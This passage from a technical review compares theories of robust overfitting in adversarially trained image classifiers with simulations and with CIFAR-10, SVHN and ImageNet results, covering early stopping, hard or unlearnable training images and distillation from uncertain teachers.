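- T1 ≈ N/(η·σ_0·σ_p³·d^(3/2)) = 20/(0.1 × 0.01 × 1 × 1,000) = 20 steps.

The constants matter at this scale. Clean examples have only a tenth of the weight in the loss, which slows learning of the signal. By the full gradient formula, a typical filter would need about 7 steps to learn the signal and about 15 to memorize an example, both well within the 100 steps. Li and Li plotted U together with the smallest, average and largest V_i during training and describe a clear three-stage transition that ends with every training example memorized. This agrees with the predicted order.

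The stages are much closer together than in the theorem, though. By the time the network has learned the signal, a typical noise component has doubled from 0.1 to about 0.2. At d = 10,000, the same component would have grown by less than 0.1%. The ratio T1/T0 equals N times the cube of the signal-to-noise ratio. The theorem assumes a signal much longer than the noise, but here the signal-to-noise ratio is 1, so T1/T0 is just the number of examples, N = 20.

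Two other conditions fail at this size. The theorem sets σ_0 to at least 1/√d, or 0.1, ignoring logarithms. With weights that large, the filters' responses to noise would start at about 1 and there would be no slow growth to observe, which may be why Li and Li chose a value ten times smaller. The proof also requires the interference between noise patches to stay below half the starting noise component, but its bound on the interference is about 2 here, while the starting component is 0.1. The run still ended as predicted, so the bound is probably much too loose.

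### An attack that removes the whole signal

The theorem requires the radius δ to be slightly smaller than α, but the simulation sets both to 10, so the attacker can erase the signal completely. Attacked copies without any signal add nothing to the signal component, which is then certain to stall after the network has fitted the clean copies. The simulation therefore tests an easier case than the one the theorem covers.

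Without logarithmic factors, the theorem's radius at d = 100 would be δ = 9. This would leave a residual signal of 1, which would restart the rapid growth of the signal component after about 74 more steps. With 20 examples, the network would memorize the noise long before that. With 200 examples, memorization would take about 150 steps, so the network would probably learn the signal first, and the robust generalization gap might disappear. A run with δ = 9 and N = 200 would have tested the limit on N that the proof seems to require.

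The clean accuracy fits the earlier one-filter example. A filter that has memorized all 20 examples has a typical response of √20 × 0.1 = 0.45 to a new noise patch, compared with 1 for the signal. It misclassifies a clean input when the noise response falls below −1, which happens about 1.3% of the time. The simulated network's clean error was 1.5%. The agreement may be a coincidence, since ten filters shared the examples, but it suggests that the small clean error comes from memorized noise at low dimension.

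### Why 17.5% is compatible with a bound of one half

A robust test accuracy of 17.5% means a robust test error of 82.5%. This is consistent with the theorem, which only shows that the error is at least about one half.

With δ = α, the signal-only attack leaves a new input with only its noise margin V, so the expected accuracy under this attack is exactly 50%. Chance can't explain the difference between 50% and 17.5%, because a test set needs at least 40 examples to give 17.5%, and 40 coin tosses give seven heads or fewer only about once in 50,000 tries. The test attack must therefore have done more than erase the signal, presumably by changing the noise patch.

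The robust training accuracy of 100% creates the opposite problem. As noted earlier, the point halfway between two examples of opposite classes can lie within the radius of both if their signals are in different patches. Swapping an input's two patches doesn't change this network's output, so the argument applies to every pair of examples from opposite classes. All the patches have a length of about 10, so the two inputs are about 20 apart and the halfway point is about 10 from each.

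For roughly half of these pairs, that point lies within the radius of both examples, so an attack that searched the whole ℓ2 ball would succeed on at least one of the two. Twenty examples form about 100 such pairs, so the network can't truly have had 100% robust training accuracy over the full ball. The attack either missed some successful perturbations or could not change every part of the input.

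Li and Li describe the attack only as "the standard PGD attack". They don't give its step size, its number of steps or restarts, or the number of test examples, and they don't say whether it could change the noise patch. They list the ℓ2 norm and a radius of 10 among their settings, which presumably apply to the test attack too. The gap between 100% and 17.5% is large enough that the network clearly treats training examples differently from new ones, but the exact size of the gap depends on these missing details.

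### Adding examples the network cannot learn

Lee and Chung simulated both ordinary adversarial training and adversarial distillation, in which a student network learns to match the probabilities given by an already robust teacher network instead of the labels. In their data, the signal patch can point along either of two directions, and they forced the student's filters to stay perpendicular to one of them. Training examples with their signal in that direction are robustly unlearnable because the student can respond only to their noise.

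They compared three ways of training a student with 80 filters, while raising the share of unlearnable examples:

- Adversarial training on the true labels.
- Distillation from a confident teacher, which has a margin of 10 on the unlearnable examples and so gives the correct label a probability of 99.995%.
- Distillation from an uncertain teacher, which gives both labels a probability of 50% on those examples.

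Under the first two, robust training accuracy reached 100% while robust test accuracy collapsed as the unlearnable share grew. With the uncertain teacher, robust test accuracy stayed high at every share tested. Lee and Chung measured robust test accuracy with 20 steps of PGD on 100 new examples, so each figure could be off by several points by chance.

The difference between the teachers comes from the loss on unlearnable examples. When the teacher gives each label 50%, the loss is lowest when the student's output is zero. Before memorization, the output on those examples is already close to zero, so there is almost no gradient, and if the output drifts, the gradient pushes it back. With a confident teacher, the loss is lowest at a large margin, which the student can reach only by fitting noise. Lee and Chung also prove that an uncertain teacher suppresses memorization for a long but limited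 time, and that the student then reaches a robust test error close to zero. Ignoring constants and logarithms, that time is about 1.5 million steps with these settings, and the simulation ran for only 4,000.

The timing of memorization fits the formulas less well. They have the same form for this network as for Li and Li's.

| Run | Signal learned, constants dropped | Signal learned, with constants | Noise memorized, constants dropped | Noise memorized, with constants | Steps run |
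|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Li | 1 | 7 | 20 | 15 | 100 |
| Lee and Chung | 80 | 73 | 31,250 | 21,000 | 4,000 |

These figures are for a typical starting value, and the filters that start highest need fewer steps. If a fifth of the training examples were unlearnable, the highest starting response among all their noise patches would be nearly four times the typical one. Even that response would need about 5,500 steps to reach order 1, so the run should have ended before any memorization.

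The high training accuracy is consistent with this estimate if Lee and Chung measured it with the training attack, which doesn't perturb the noise. An unlearnable example then counts as correct as soon as V is slightly positive. In 4,000 steps V would rise by about seven times its typical starting size, which is enough to make the margins of nearly all these examples positive but still tiny. However, such small noise components shouldn't make robust test accuracy collapse.

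Momentum could explain the faster memorization. Lee and Chung used a momentum of 0.9 for their image experiments, and the same setting here would make memorization roughly ten times faster, but they describe the simulation as following the exact conditions of the theory, which uses plain gradient descent. Interference between noise patches is another possible explanation. The 200 training examples contain 600 noise patches in a space of only 98 dimensions, so the patches overlap far more than the proof allows. The proof requires d to be at least about N², which would be 40,000 here, and it covers at most about log d unlearnable examples, which at d = 100 is four, or 2% of the training set. The simulation therefore suggests that the theorem's conclusion holds more widely than its conditions, but it doesn't confirm the predicted timescale.

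### Where overfitting becomes benign in a transformer

Zhang and colleagues varied the data much more widely. They trained a small transformer for each combination of N and signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) in the ranges given in the first table, using a 20-step PGD attack on every token. In heatmaps of clean and robust test accuracy, they report a clear boundary between high and low accuracy where N·SNR² is constant.

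Their theorem proves that a large enough N·SNR² is sufficient for benign overfitting, but not that it is necessary. The low accuracy on the other side of the boundary suggests that a similar condition is also necessary.

The range of N is too narrow to determine the exponent, though. If the boundary were N·SNR² = 1, it would run from an SNR of 0.71 at N = 2 to 0.21 at N = 22. With N·SNR³, the quantity that sets the order of learning in the patch model, it would run from 0.79 to 0.36. These boundaries are hard to distinguish on a grid where the SNR varies by a factor of 100.

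The constant also seems far from 1. In separate runs with the SNR fixed at 12, robust test accuracy improved only when N was large, even though N·SNR² is already 288 at N = 2. Very small training sets may fail simply because two random examples have the same label half the time, in which case the network is trained on only one class.

These runs are also far outside the conditions of the proof. With 22 examples and a target loss of 0.01, the proof requires a dimension above 10^13, but the simulation uses 1,024. The predicted pattern still appears, which is encouraging for the theory because it suggests that such a large dimension is needed only for the proof technique.

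The radius in the heatmaps is 5% of the signal strength, slightly more than a transformer that averaged its 16 tokens could withstand. The high robust accuracy therefore implies that attention had learned to favour the signal token.

Zhang and colleagues tested this more directly in three further runs with 25 examples, two tokens and an SNR of 16:

| Radius as a share of α | Robust training loss | Attention |
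|---|---|---|
| 2% | Fell to zero fastest | Concentrated on the signal token |
| 10% | Fell to zero more slowly | Stayed nearly uniform |
| 50% | Did not fall | – |

The first two runs match the theorem's two ranges. In the 10% run, the matrix that carries token content to the output grew the most, as the theorem predicts.

However, we can learn little about overfitting from these runs. A noise token here has a length of about 1.6, while the signal has a length of about 26. At a radius of 10%, the attacker can move each token by 2.6, which is enough to replace the noise entirely, so the network must have fitted the attacked examples by learning the signal rather than memorizing the noise.

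Zhang and colleagues connect the failure at a radius of 50% of α to their theorem that no classifier can be robust once the radius reaches α, but the theorem doesn't apply at that smaller radius. A better explanation is that a network with uniform attention over two tokens can withstand a radius of only about 35% of α. A network that had learned to attend to the signal token could in principle withstand up to 71%, so the failure comes from how training went, not from a limit set by the data.

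## Comparison with robust-overfitting curves on real images

Real images are a harder test for the proofs than data drawn from the models they assume. Most of the evidence comes from Rice and colleagues, who trained networks against PGD on four image datasets and tracked robust test error throughout training.

### The curves measured in 2020

The datasets were SVHN (photographs of house numbers), CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (photographs similar to CIFAR-10's, in a hundred classes) and ImageNet (larger photographs in a thousand classes). Most runs used an 18-layer ResNet. The ℓ∞ run on CIFAR-10 used a Wide ResNet with ten times the usual number of filters in each layer, and the ImageNet runs used a 50-layer ResNet.

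The table gives test errors in percent. "Best" is the lowest robust test error at any point in training, and "final" is the average over the last five epochs (passes through the training set).

| Images | Radius | Robust error, best | Robust error, final | Rise | Clean error, at best epoch → final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 39.0 | 45.6 | 6.6 | 10.2 → 10.0 |
| SVHN | ℓ2, 128/255 | 25.2 | 26.4 | 1.2 | 7.2 → 7.0 |
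| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 43.2 | 51.4 | 8.2 | 13.9 → 13.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 128/255 | 28.4 | 31.1 | 2.7 | 11.3 → 11.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 71.9 | 78.6 | 6.7 | 47.3 → 45.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ2, 128/255 | 56.8 | 62.5 | 5.7 | 37.5 → 39.9 |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 62.7 | 85.5 | 22.8 | 37.0 → 50.5 |
| ImageNet | ℓ2 | 63.0 | 94.8 | 31.8 | 40.1 → 63.2 |

The ImageNet rows are less reliable than the others. Rice and colleagues continued training networks that another group had released, and the error fluctuated so much that the final ℓ∞ figure has a standard deviation of almost 9 points. They also give three different radii for the ℓ2 run (76/255, 128/255 and 3).

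On CIFAR-10, training lasted 200 epochs with a learning rate that started at 0.1 and was divided by ten after epochs 100 and 150. Robust test error dropped sharply just after the first cut, reached its minimum of 43.2%, and then climbed, while robust training error kept falling. On SVHN, robust test error began rising before any cut, and in the ℓ2 run it began rising after the ninth epoch. SVHN training started at a learning rate of 0.01, which CIFAR-10 training reached only after its first cut.

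Rice and colleagues also tried schedules that lower the learning rate more smoothly. The curves became smoother, but most still reached their minimum well before the end of training and then rose. The exception was a cyclic schedule, which raises the learning rate and then returns it to zero, and whose best epoch came near the end. None of the smoother schedules reached an error as low as the abrupt schedule did.

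### Stopping early and other remedies

Early stopping means keeping the network from the epoch with the lowest robust error on held-out images. Rice and colleagues held out 1,000 CIFAR-10 training images to choose the epoch. The ResNet they selected had a robust test error of 46.9%, compared with 46.7% at the epoch with the lowest robust test error.

Keeping the best epoch lowered robust error as much as several years of new algorithms had. TRADES, a training method that balances clean error against robust error, had a reported robust test error of 43.4% on CIFAR-10. Rice and colleagues trained the same network with plain PGD training, kept its best epoch, and got 42.3% against the same attack. When they ran TRADES to the end of the longer schedule, its robust error rose to 50.6%.

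Other remedies did worse than stopping early. Cutout, which blanks out a random square of each training image, ended at 48.8% after a rise of about 2 points. Mixup, which trains on blends of two images, ended at 49.1%. The memorization account would lead us to expect a smaller rise with cutout, because if the network fits images through accidental details, hiding a different part of the image each time should make this harder. Strong penalties on the size of the weights also removed the rise, but they made the network worse throughout.

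### Later measurements and more data

Lee and Chung found the same curve in 2026. Under standard PGD training, robust test accuracy peaked early and then declined while robust training accuracy kept rising. They also tried self-distillation, in which a student network learns from the outputs of a teacher network of the same kind. Using a teacher saved at its best epoch reduced the decline in the student's robust test accuracy, while using one saved at the end of training made the decline worse.

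Extra data seems to matter more. Rice and colleagues added 500,000 unlabelled images to CIFAR-10, labelled them with an ordinary classifier, and filled half of every training batch with them. The best robust test error fell to 40.2%. The final average was 47.1%, but the gap came from swings of almost 10 points between epochs, and the smoothed curve was fairly flat.

The patch model gives a reason to expect this, since more examples delay memorization but not the regrowth of the signal.

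It is less clear whether robust overfitting is part of a broader phenomenon. In *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*, Lin (2025) argues that ordinary, robust and catastrophic overfitting all involve over-memorizing particular training patterns. Rice and colleagues treated robust and catastrophic overfitting as separate, and one of their experiments supports this distinction. Training against a one-step attack with a step size of 10/255 eventually led to catastrophic overfitting. Reducing the step size to 7/255 prevented it, but robust test error still rose from 53.7% to 59.8%.

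### Fitting the training set takes a large network

*Towards Understanding Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (Li and Li, 2023), another version of the paper with the patch-model theorem, trained networks of different sizes with PGD. Its CIFAR-10 experiments used a 34-layer Wide ResNet, a radius of 8/255 and 200 epochs. The last column below gives the accuracies as numbers of images.

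| Width factor | Robust training accuracy | Training images still misclassified under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64.19% | about 17,900 |
| 2 | 79.82% | about 10,100 |
| 5 | 97.37% | about 1,300 |
| 10 | 99.57% | about 200 |

They report that the robust generalization gap stays large at first as the network grows, then gradually narrows.

On MNIST, with a radius of 0.3, the three smallest versions of a LeNet gave every image the same label, so their robust training accuracy was 11.7%. The next size up reached 99.3%. The small networks were accurate after ordinary training, so the difficulty came from the attack.

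Li and Li connect these results to their theorem that roughly N·D extra parameters are enough to store the training examples. For CIFAR-10, N·D is about 154 million, but a 34-layer Wide ResNet of width 5 already fits 97% of the training images under attack with only about 12 million parameters. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which gives only an upper limit on the parameters needed, but it means N·D doesn't predict the network size at which fitting begins.

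The small MNIST networks also behave differently from the one in the training theorem. That network always learns to classify clean inputs first because its loss includes clean examples. The small LeNets were trained on attacked images and learned nothing useful, even for classifying clean ones.

### How steep the loss is around training images and new ones

Li and Li also averaged the steepest slope of the loss within the radius, over the training images ("local flatness") or over the data distribution ("global flatness"). Despite the names, larger values mean a steeper loss. During adversarial training on CIFAR-10, the global measure grew much faster than the local one, and the robust generalization gap grew along with it.

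They back this up with a bound:

robust test loss ≤ robust training loss + N^(−1/(D+2)) × constant × (global steepness).

The factor in front is meant to shrink as the number of training examples N grows. For CIFAR-10, N is 50,000 and D is 3,072, which makes the factor 0.996. Halving it would take about 10^925 times as many images. So the bound doesn't explain why more data helps, and it is useful only when the global steepness is already small.

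Their second result is that robust test loss exceeds clean test loss by at least a constant times δ times the average slope at new images. Suppose the absolute slopes for all the colour values of an image add up to 20. Moving every value by 8/255 in the worst direction then raises the loss by about 20 × 8/255, or 0.63. A steep loss around new images is therefore nearly the same thing as a high robust test loss, so the growth in steepness is weak evidence about what causes the high robust test loss.

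The slope of the loss near training images is more informative, because it distinguishes between Li and Li's two descriptions of memorization. They found that the loss is flat inside the training radius, which matches the ball classifier. It doesn't match the patch-model network, because an unrestricted attacker can fool that network on its training examples using a small part of the radius. What real networks store about their training images therefore holds up against perturbations in every direction that PGD can find.

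### Which observations the theorems account for

The next table compares eight observations with Li and Li's theorem and with Lee and Chung's, in which the network memorizes only the training examples whose feature it can't learn.

| Observation on real images | Li and Li | Lee and Chung |
|---|---|---|
| Clean test error is fairly low | Yes, given clean examples in the loss | Yes, for learnable images |
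| Robust training error approaches zero | Yes, against the signal-only attack | Yes, against the signal-only attack |
| The network learns shared features first and fits hard examples later | Yes | Yes |
| Final robust test error is far better than chance | No | No |
| Robust test error falls, then rises | No | Mostly |
| The rise follows a cut in the learning rate | No | No |
| The rise is larger for stronger attacks | Partly | Not directly |
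| Wider networks have lower robust test error | No | Partly |

In both theorems clean test error goes to zero, but adversarially trained networks misclassify 13.4% of clean CIFAR-10 test images and 45.9% of CIFAR-100 ones. Ordinary training gets CIFAR-10 error down to about 5%, and neither theorem explains why adversarial training does worse. The theorems agree better with how clean error changes while robust test error rises. On SVHN and CIFAR-10, clean error fell slightly during this period, as we would expect if memorized details hardly affect the margins of new clean images. But the ℓ2 run on CIFAR-100 lost 2.4 points of clean accuracy, and the ImageNet runs lost much more.

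Both theorems predict that the network ends up fitting the attacked training set, and wide networks do so in experiments. A Wide ResNet of width 1 does not, even after 200 epochs. The theorems exclude this case by assuming enough filters and training steps. They also measure training error only against an attack that does not change the noise patches, while the wide CIFAR-10 networks fit training images that PGD can perturb anywhere.

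Rice and colleagues found that, at every network width, robust training error was higher at the epoch with the lowest robust test error than at the final epoch. Lee and Chung's counts suggest which images make up the difference. They trained ten 34-layer Wide ResNets of width 10 with PGD and took each at its peak robust test accuracy. All ten misclassified a common set of 2,608 training images. Li and Li's network of the same size misclassified only about 200 training images under attack at the end of training. If the two set-ups are comparable, the network fits most of those 2,608 images after the peak. This is probably the best support on real images for the order of learning in both theorems.

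An adversarially trained network keeps a good deal of robustness on new images, even at the end of training. Its final robust error is 51.4% on CIFAR-10 and 78.6% on CIFAR-100, while guessing would give 90% and 99%. The CIFAR-10 error is close to the theorems' figure of one half only by coincidence, since guessing gives one half only when there are two classes.

One could reconcile the theorems with the real-image curves by applying them only to images with faint features and assuming that the network classifies the others robustly. That seems to me a reasonable picture, but neither proof covers a mixture of the two kinds of image.

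### The peak, and the error that is already there

Li and Li's theorem doesn't produce a peak in robust test accuracy, which stays near chance throughout under its assumptions. Lee and Chung's theorem comes much closer. Robust test error goes to zero when the network can learn every example. If a few examples are unlearnable, the error should still fall toward zero until the network starts to memorize them, and then rise. Similarly, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025) conclude from theory and experiments in *On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training* that hard adversarial examples make overfitting more severe.

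But this gives the wrong size for the error at the peak. In the theorem's setting it should be close to zero, while on CIFAR-10 it was 43.2%. Subtracting clean error shows how much the attack adds:

| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | Best epoch | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Robust test error | 43.2 | 51.4 |
| Clean test error | 13.9 | 13.4 |
| Errors added by the attack | 29.3 | 38.0 |

The decline adds 8.7 points to the errors caused by the attack. Late memorization can explain these points but not the other 29.3, which are already present at the best epoch.

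Unlearnable images could account for part of what remains. Lee and Chung's test data contain only learnable examples, but real test sets presumably contain unlearnable ones too. In their experiments, all ten PGD-trained ResNet-18s misclassified the same 8,360 training images at their peak, about 17% of the training set. If 17% of test images are equally hard, they would explain about a third of the 46.7% robust error that Rice and colleagues measured for an early-stopped ResNet of that size.

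### Why the learning rate is a problem for both theorems

Both proofs keep the learning rate constant, and in their formulas the number of steps needed to learn the signal and the number needed to learn the noise are both inversely proportional to it. Cutting the learning rate by a factor of ten should therefore only make training ten times slower.

In the CIFAR-10 run, the first 100 epochs, at a learning rate of 0.1, add up to 10 units of this "training time", and the remaining 100 add 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55. The theorems would therefore require the network to finish memorizing within the last 5% of training time, which starts when the learning rate drops.

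A coincidence like this should disappear when the cut moves. Rice and colleagues tried making the first cut at epoch 60, which gives a run of 150 epochs 6 + 0.9 = 6.9 units of training time. The standard run reached 6.9 units at about epoch 69, long before its decline. Based on training time as the theorems measure it, the run with the early cut should have ended without any decline, but they still saw robust overfitting.

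The learning rate after the cut also matters. Their lowest robust test error was 49.3% when they cut the rate from 0.1 to 0.05, 46.7% when they cut it to 0.01, and 46.0% when they cut it to 0.006. Together with the early rise on SVHN, this suggests that the network begins to overfit once the learning rate falls below a threshold.

One plausible explanation is that large steps on small random batches keep disturbing the fine adjustments that fit individual images, while smaller steps let these adjustments accumulate. Neither theorem can capture this, because both assume that every step uses the whole training set. A proof would need to cover stochastic gradient descent and perhaps a changing step size.

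### Radius and width

The rise in robust test error was larger under the ℓ∞ attack than under the weaker ℓ2 attack on SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-10 comparison mixes two architectures, but the SVHN comparison uses the same one for both attacks, and the error rose 6.6 points under ℓ∞ and 1.2 points under ℓ2. The milder decline in robust performance on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255 also suggests that robust overfitting is smaller under weaker attacks.

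Li and Li's theorem covers only an attack radius that removes nearly all of the signal, but their equations also apply to smaller radii. In the example with 20 training examples, memorization takes 1.9 million steps and happens before the network's signal component can start growing quickly again. If the attack left 10% of the signal instead of 1%, the gradient on that component would be a thousand times larger, and its fast growth would restart after about 7,500 steps. The network would then learn the signal well enough to fit the attacked examples without memorizing them.

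The model predicts the right direction of change, but it switches from one outcome to the other, while real networks change more gradually. Photographs contain features of many strengths, and a larger radius probably wipes out more of them, which could smooth out the switch. Lee and Chung's theorem could give a similar effect if a larger radius made more examples unlearnable, but they take the set of unlearnable examples as given.

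Width is harder for Li and Li's theorem. Rice and colleagues compared 28-layer Wide ResNets on CIFAR-10:

| Width factor | Best robust test error | Final robust test error | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 43.2 | 51.4 | 8.2 |
| 20 | 41.8 | 48.8 | 7.0 |

Beyond a width of 5, the final error kept falling as the networks grew, although every network had clearly higher error at its final epoch than at its best. In the patch model, extra filters increase the network's random response to new noise, so a wider network does no better under attack and may do worse.

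Lee and Chung can explain at least part of the benefit of size. They counted the training images that 60 networks of the same architecture all misclassified at their peaks, using six training methods and ten random seeds each:

| Architecture | Images that all 60 networks misclassified |
|---|---|
| MobileNet-V2 | 8,979 |
| ResNet-18 | 5,217 |
| Wide ResNet, 28 layers, width 10 | 1,697 |
| Wide ResNet, 34 layers, width 10 | 1,559 |

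A larger network has fewer images that it can fit only by memorizing, so these images should raise its robust test error less. However, the theorem doesn't predict a gradual improvement. It allows at most about log d unlearnable examples, which is about 8 even when d is the dimension of a whole CIFAR-10 image, and a few are enough to push robust test error to about one half. Real networks have hundreds of times as many such images and still classify about half of new images correctly under attack.

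## Real-image experiments on which examples and features drive robust overfitting

Several explanations fit the same robust-overfitting curve. To distinguish them, researchers have changed one part of training, such as the images, the labels or the attack strength, and checked whether robust test accuracy still declined. Others have measured which features a network relies on before and after the decline. Most of these experiments use CIFAR-10, an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 and a first learning-rate cut at epoch 100.

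### Fitting random labels

The memorization proofs assume that a network can fit attacked images without learning anything general from them. *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* tested this by giving the CIFAR-10 training images random labels, so that no feature shared between images could help predict the labels. A 28-layer Wide ResNet trained with TRADES fitted nearly 100% of the images under attack, but standard PGD training of the same network failed to converge.

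The network therefore has enough capacity, and the difference comes from the loss. TRADES includes a loss on clean images, and accuracy on clean training images began to rise in the first 25 epochs, before accuracy under attack did. PGD training has no clean term. When the researchers added one and gradually shifted the loss weight from clean to attacked images, PGD training fitted the random labels too. They attribute its failure without the clean term to unstable gradients, since the attack changes whenever the network's weights change, which makes the gradients for the same images point in different directions from one epoch to the next.

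This partly supports the memorization proofs. Networks can store attacked images, and including clean examples in the loss helps them do so. But the patch model does not explain why PGD training fails. Its attack changes only the signal and leaves the noise patches intact, so the network can fit any labels through those patches, with or without clean examples in the loss. PGD, by contrast, can disturb every detail that a network could store.

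The same paper found that hard images are largely the same for different networks. It ranked the training images by adversarial loss on each of two networks with different random seeds. Kendall's rank coefficient between the rankings was 0.85, so they agreed on the order of about 92% of pairs. The paper argues that these images are hard because one-hot labels are too confident for images near a class boundary, since an attacker can easily push such an image across. The agreement between the rankings shows that hardness is mostly a property of the images, but it doesn't show why they are hard.

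### Removing the hardest images

Lee and colleagues ranked the CIFAR-10 training images by how often networks misclassified them during training. After the learning-rate cut, robust training accuracy on the 10,000 hardest images began to rise and robust test accuracy began to fall. Accuracy on the 10,000 easiest images did not change.

This is the order of events in Lee and Chung's theorem. But the cut could cause both changes without one causing the other, so it matters what happens when the hard images are missing. The table gives test accuracies in percent.

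| Training images | Ordinary training, clean | Adversarial training, clean | Adversarial training, robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 50,000 | – | 87.19 | 51.80 |
| Without the 10,000 easiest | – | 87.27 | 49.71 |
| Without the 10,000 hardest | – | 84.70 | 53.36 |
| Only the 10,000 easiest | 78.46 | 61.63 | 39.56 |
| Only the 10,000 hardest | 77.60 | 19.92 | 8.68 |

Removing the hardest fifth of the training data raised robust accuracy by 1.6 points, although removing that much data usually hurts. Removing more lowered robust accuracy again, and the benefit shrank at smaller radii. Lee and Chung's theorem predicts the gain. It also predicts that clean accuracy should not depend on the hard images, yet clean accuracy fell by 2.5 points.

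The last row suggests why. Ordinary training on the hardest images alone gives 77.6% clean accuracy, almost the same as training on the easiest. The hard images therefore contain plenty of useful information, but mostly in features that an attacker can destroy. Neither of the two memorization theorems includes such features.

The 77.6% in the same row is evidence that most of the hard images are labelled correctly, because ordinary training could not have reached it if most of the 10,000 labels were wrong. Some labels may still be wrong, and many of the images are probably atypical of their class.

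Lee and colleagues also replaced the labels of the 5,000 hardest images with random ones, and robust test accuracy followed nearly the same curve as before. When they did this to the 5,000 easiest images, robust test accuracy declined throughout training. This is a sharper test of Lee and Chung's account, because in their model the network cannot detect the feature of an unlearnable example and the example's noise is unrelated to its label, so a random label should do no more harm than the true one. The robust accuracies are consistent with this, but clean accuracy again is not, since it fell when the hard images lost their true labels.

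Lee and colleagues' theory of these results is weaker than the experiments. In their linear model, a hard example has no robust feature but has a "memorization feature", which survives the attack on training examples and fails on new ones. The model assumes memorization instead of deriving it from training. They prove that adding hard examples lowers robust accuracy on normal ones. But in their formula, hard examples only scale down the weight on the robust feature, which cannot change predictions on normal examples unless the classifier has a nonzero bias. With two balanced, symmetric classes, the natural bias is zero, so accuracy on normal examples stays the same.

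### Images that a given architecture never learns

Lee and Chung instead called an image unlearnable if all 60 networks of a given architecture misclassify it at their peak, and learnable if all 60 classify it correctly. The 60 networks come from PGD training, TRADES and distillation from four different teachers.

| Architecture | Unlearnable | Learnable | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 5,217 | 21,899 | 22,884 |
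| Wide ResNet, 34 layers, width 10 | 1,559 | 16,397 | 32,044 |

The theorem covers only the first two kinds of image, but a large share of CIFAR-10 lies between them. It is also unclear how well the counts reflect what an architecture can learn. All ten wide networks trained with PGD misclassified the same 2,608 images, while all ten networks of the same architecture distilled from an uncertain teacher misclassified the same 9,682. Either distillation prevented the students from learning images they could otherwise have learned, or the PGD-trained networks had already memorized thousands of images by their peak. In the second case, the count of 1,559 is too low.

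The dependence on architecture is further evidence that wrong labels are not the main cause. A wrong label is wrong for every network, but most of the ResNet-18's unlearnable images are not unlearnable for the wide network. Lee and Chung also reconstructed images from a ResNet-18's internal representations, and the learnable images came out recognizable while the unlearnable ones came out distorted. This adds little, because we would expect poor reconstructions of images chosen for being misclassified.

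Their main experiment changed the mixture. They built CIFAR-10 training sets from learnable images only, then replaced up to 20% of them with unlearnable ones. With only 5,217 unlearnable images available, a set with 20% of them can contain at most about 26,000 images, so these runs probably used about half of CIFAR-10. They trained ResNet-18s on these sets in three ways:

- **PGD training.** Robust test accuracy fell as the unlearnable share rose, and the gap between robust training and test accuracy widened.
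- **Distillation from a confident teacher.** The result was the same.
- **Distillation from an uncertain teacher.** Robust test accuracy stayed stable even at 20%, and robust training accuracy levelled off below 100%.

Replacing learnable images also leaves fewer useful ones, which could by itself lower robust accuracy. The third run partly controls for this, because its student also trained without those learnable images and did not get worse.

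These results support the theorem's claim that unlearnable images do harm when the network has to fit them confidently. They are also consistent with the one-hot-label account, which makes the same prediction for images near a class boundary.

### Softer labels and uncertain teachers

Several remedies discourage the network from fitting hard images confidently. *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* uses temporal ensembling, which keeps a running average of the network's past predictions for each training image and penalizes new predictions that differ from it. If the average gives the true class of a hard image a probability of 20%, raising the network's prediction from 20% to 90% lowers the usual loss by about 1.5 but adds a penalty of at least 30 × 0.7², or 14.7, at the paper's full penalty weight of 30. The network therefore cannot quickly become confident about that image.

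The paper compared this method with others on a ResNet-18. The table shows robust test accuracy in percent against ten steps of PGD.

| Training method | Best epoch | Final epoch | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 52.64 | 44.92 | 7.72 |
| With label smoothing | 53.70 | 48.90 | 4.80 |
| With co-teaching | 51.27 | 50.52 | 0.75 |
| With temporal ensembling | 55.79 | 54.83 | 0.96 |

Label smoothing moves a little of every label's weight to the other classes, whether or not the image is hard. In co-teaching, two networks choose images for each other and leave out those whose labels look unreliable. Co-teaching nearly removed the decline, but its peak was lower, probably because it trains on less data.

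Lee and Chung compared two teachers whose predictions differ strongly in entropy, a measure of how evenly a prediction spreads over the classes. An even guess among ten classes has an entropy of 2.30, using natural logarithms. On unlearnable images, the uncertain teacher's average entropy was 1.882, about that of an even guess among six or seven classes. The confident teacher's was 0.059, which corresponds to about 99% confidence in one class. The next table shows the results averaged over five distillation methods.

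| | Confident teacher | Uncertain teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Final clean accuracy | 84.33 | 85.10 |
| Final robust accuracy, 20 steps of PGD | 42.46 | 54.97 |
| Final robust accuracy, AutoAttack | 40.68 | 50.59 |
| Drop in robust accuracy from peak to end | 7.23 | 0.53 |
| Final robust training accuracy minus robust test accuracy | 53.20 | 28.13 |

The direction agrees with the theorem for every distillation method. The drop was 5.06 to 8.04 points with the confident teacher and at most 0.71 with the uncertain one. But in the theorem the uncertain teacher's student ends with almost no robust test error, while here the student still misclassifies about half of the test images under AutoAttack. The uncertain teacher nearly eliminated the decline but left most of the error already present at the peak.

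The uncertain teacher also seems to do more than prevent late memorization. If the drops refer to 20-step PGD, the two groups of students peaked at about 49.7% and 55.5%, so they differed by nearly six points before either group declined.

Lee and Chung turn the finding into a rule for choosing teachers, which they call the Unlearnable-Entropy Criterion:

1. Train one reference network with PGD and stop at its peak robust accuracy.
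2. Collect the training images that it misclassifies there, as a cheap substitute for the 60-network intersection.
3. Attack each candidate teacher on these images with ten steps of PGD, and measure its average entropy.
4. Choose the teacher with the highest entropy.

Across many publicly available robust networks, the student's final robust accuracy correlated strongly with this entropy and negatively with the teacher's own robust accuracy under AutoAttack.

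The criterion looks useful in practice, but it is confounded as evidence about the cause. The teachers differ in size, training data and training method, and a teacher that is uncertain about hard images is probably less confident about many others too. A cleaner test would flatten the confident teacher's predictions on only the unlearnable images.

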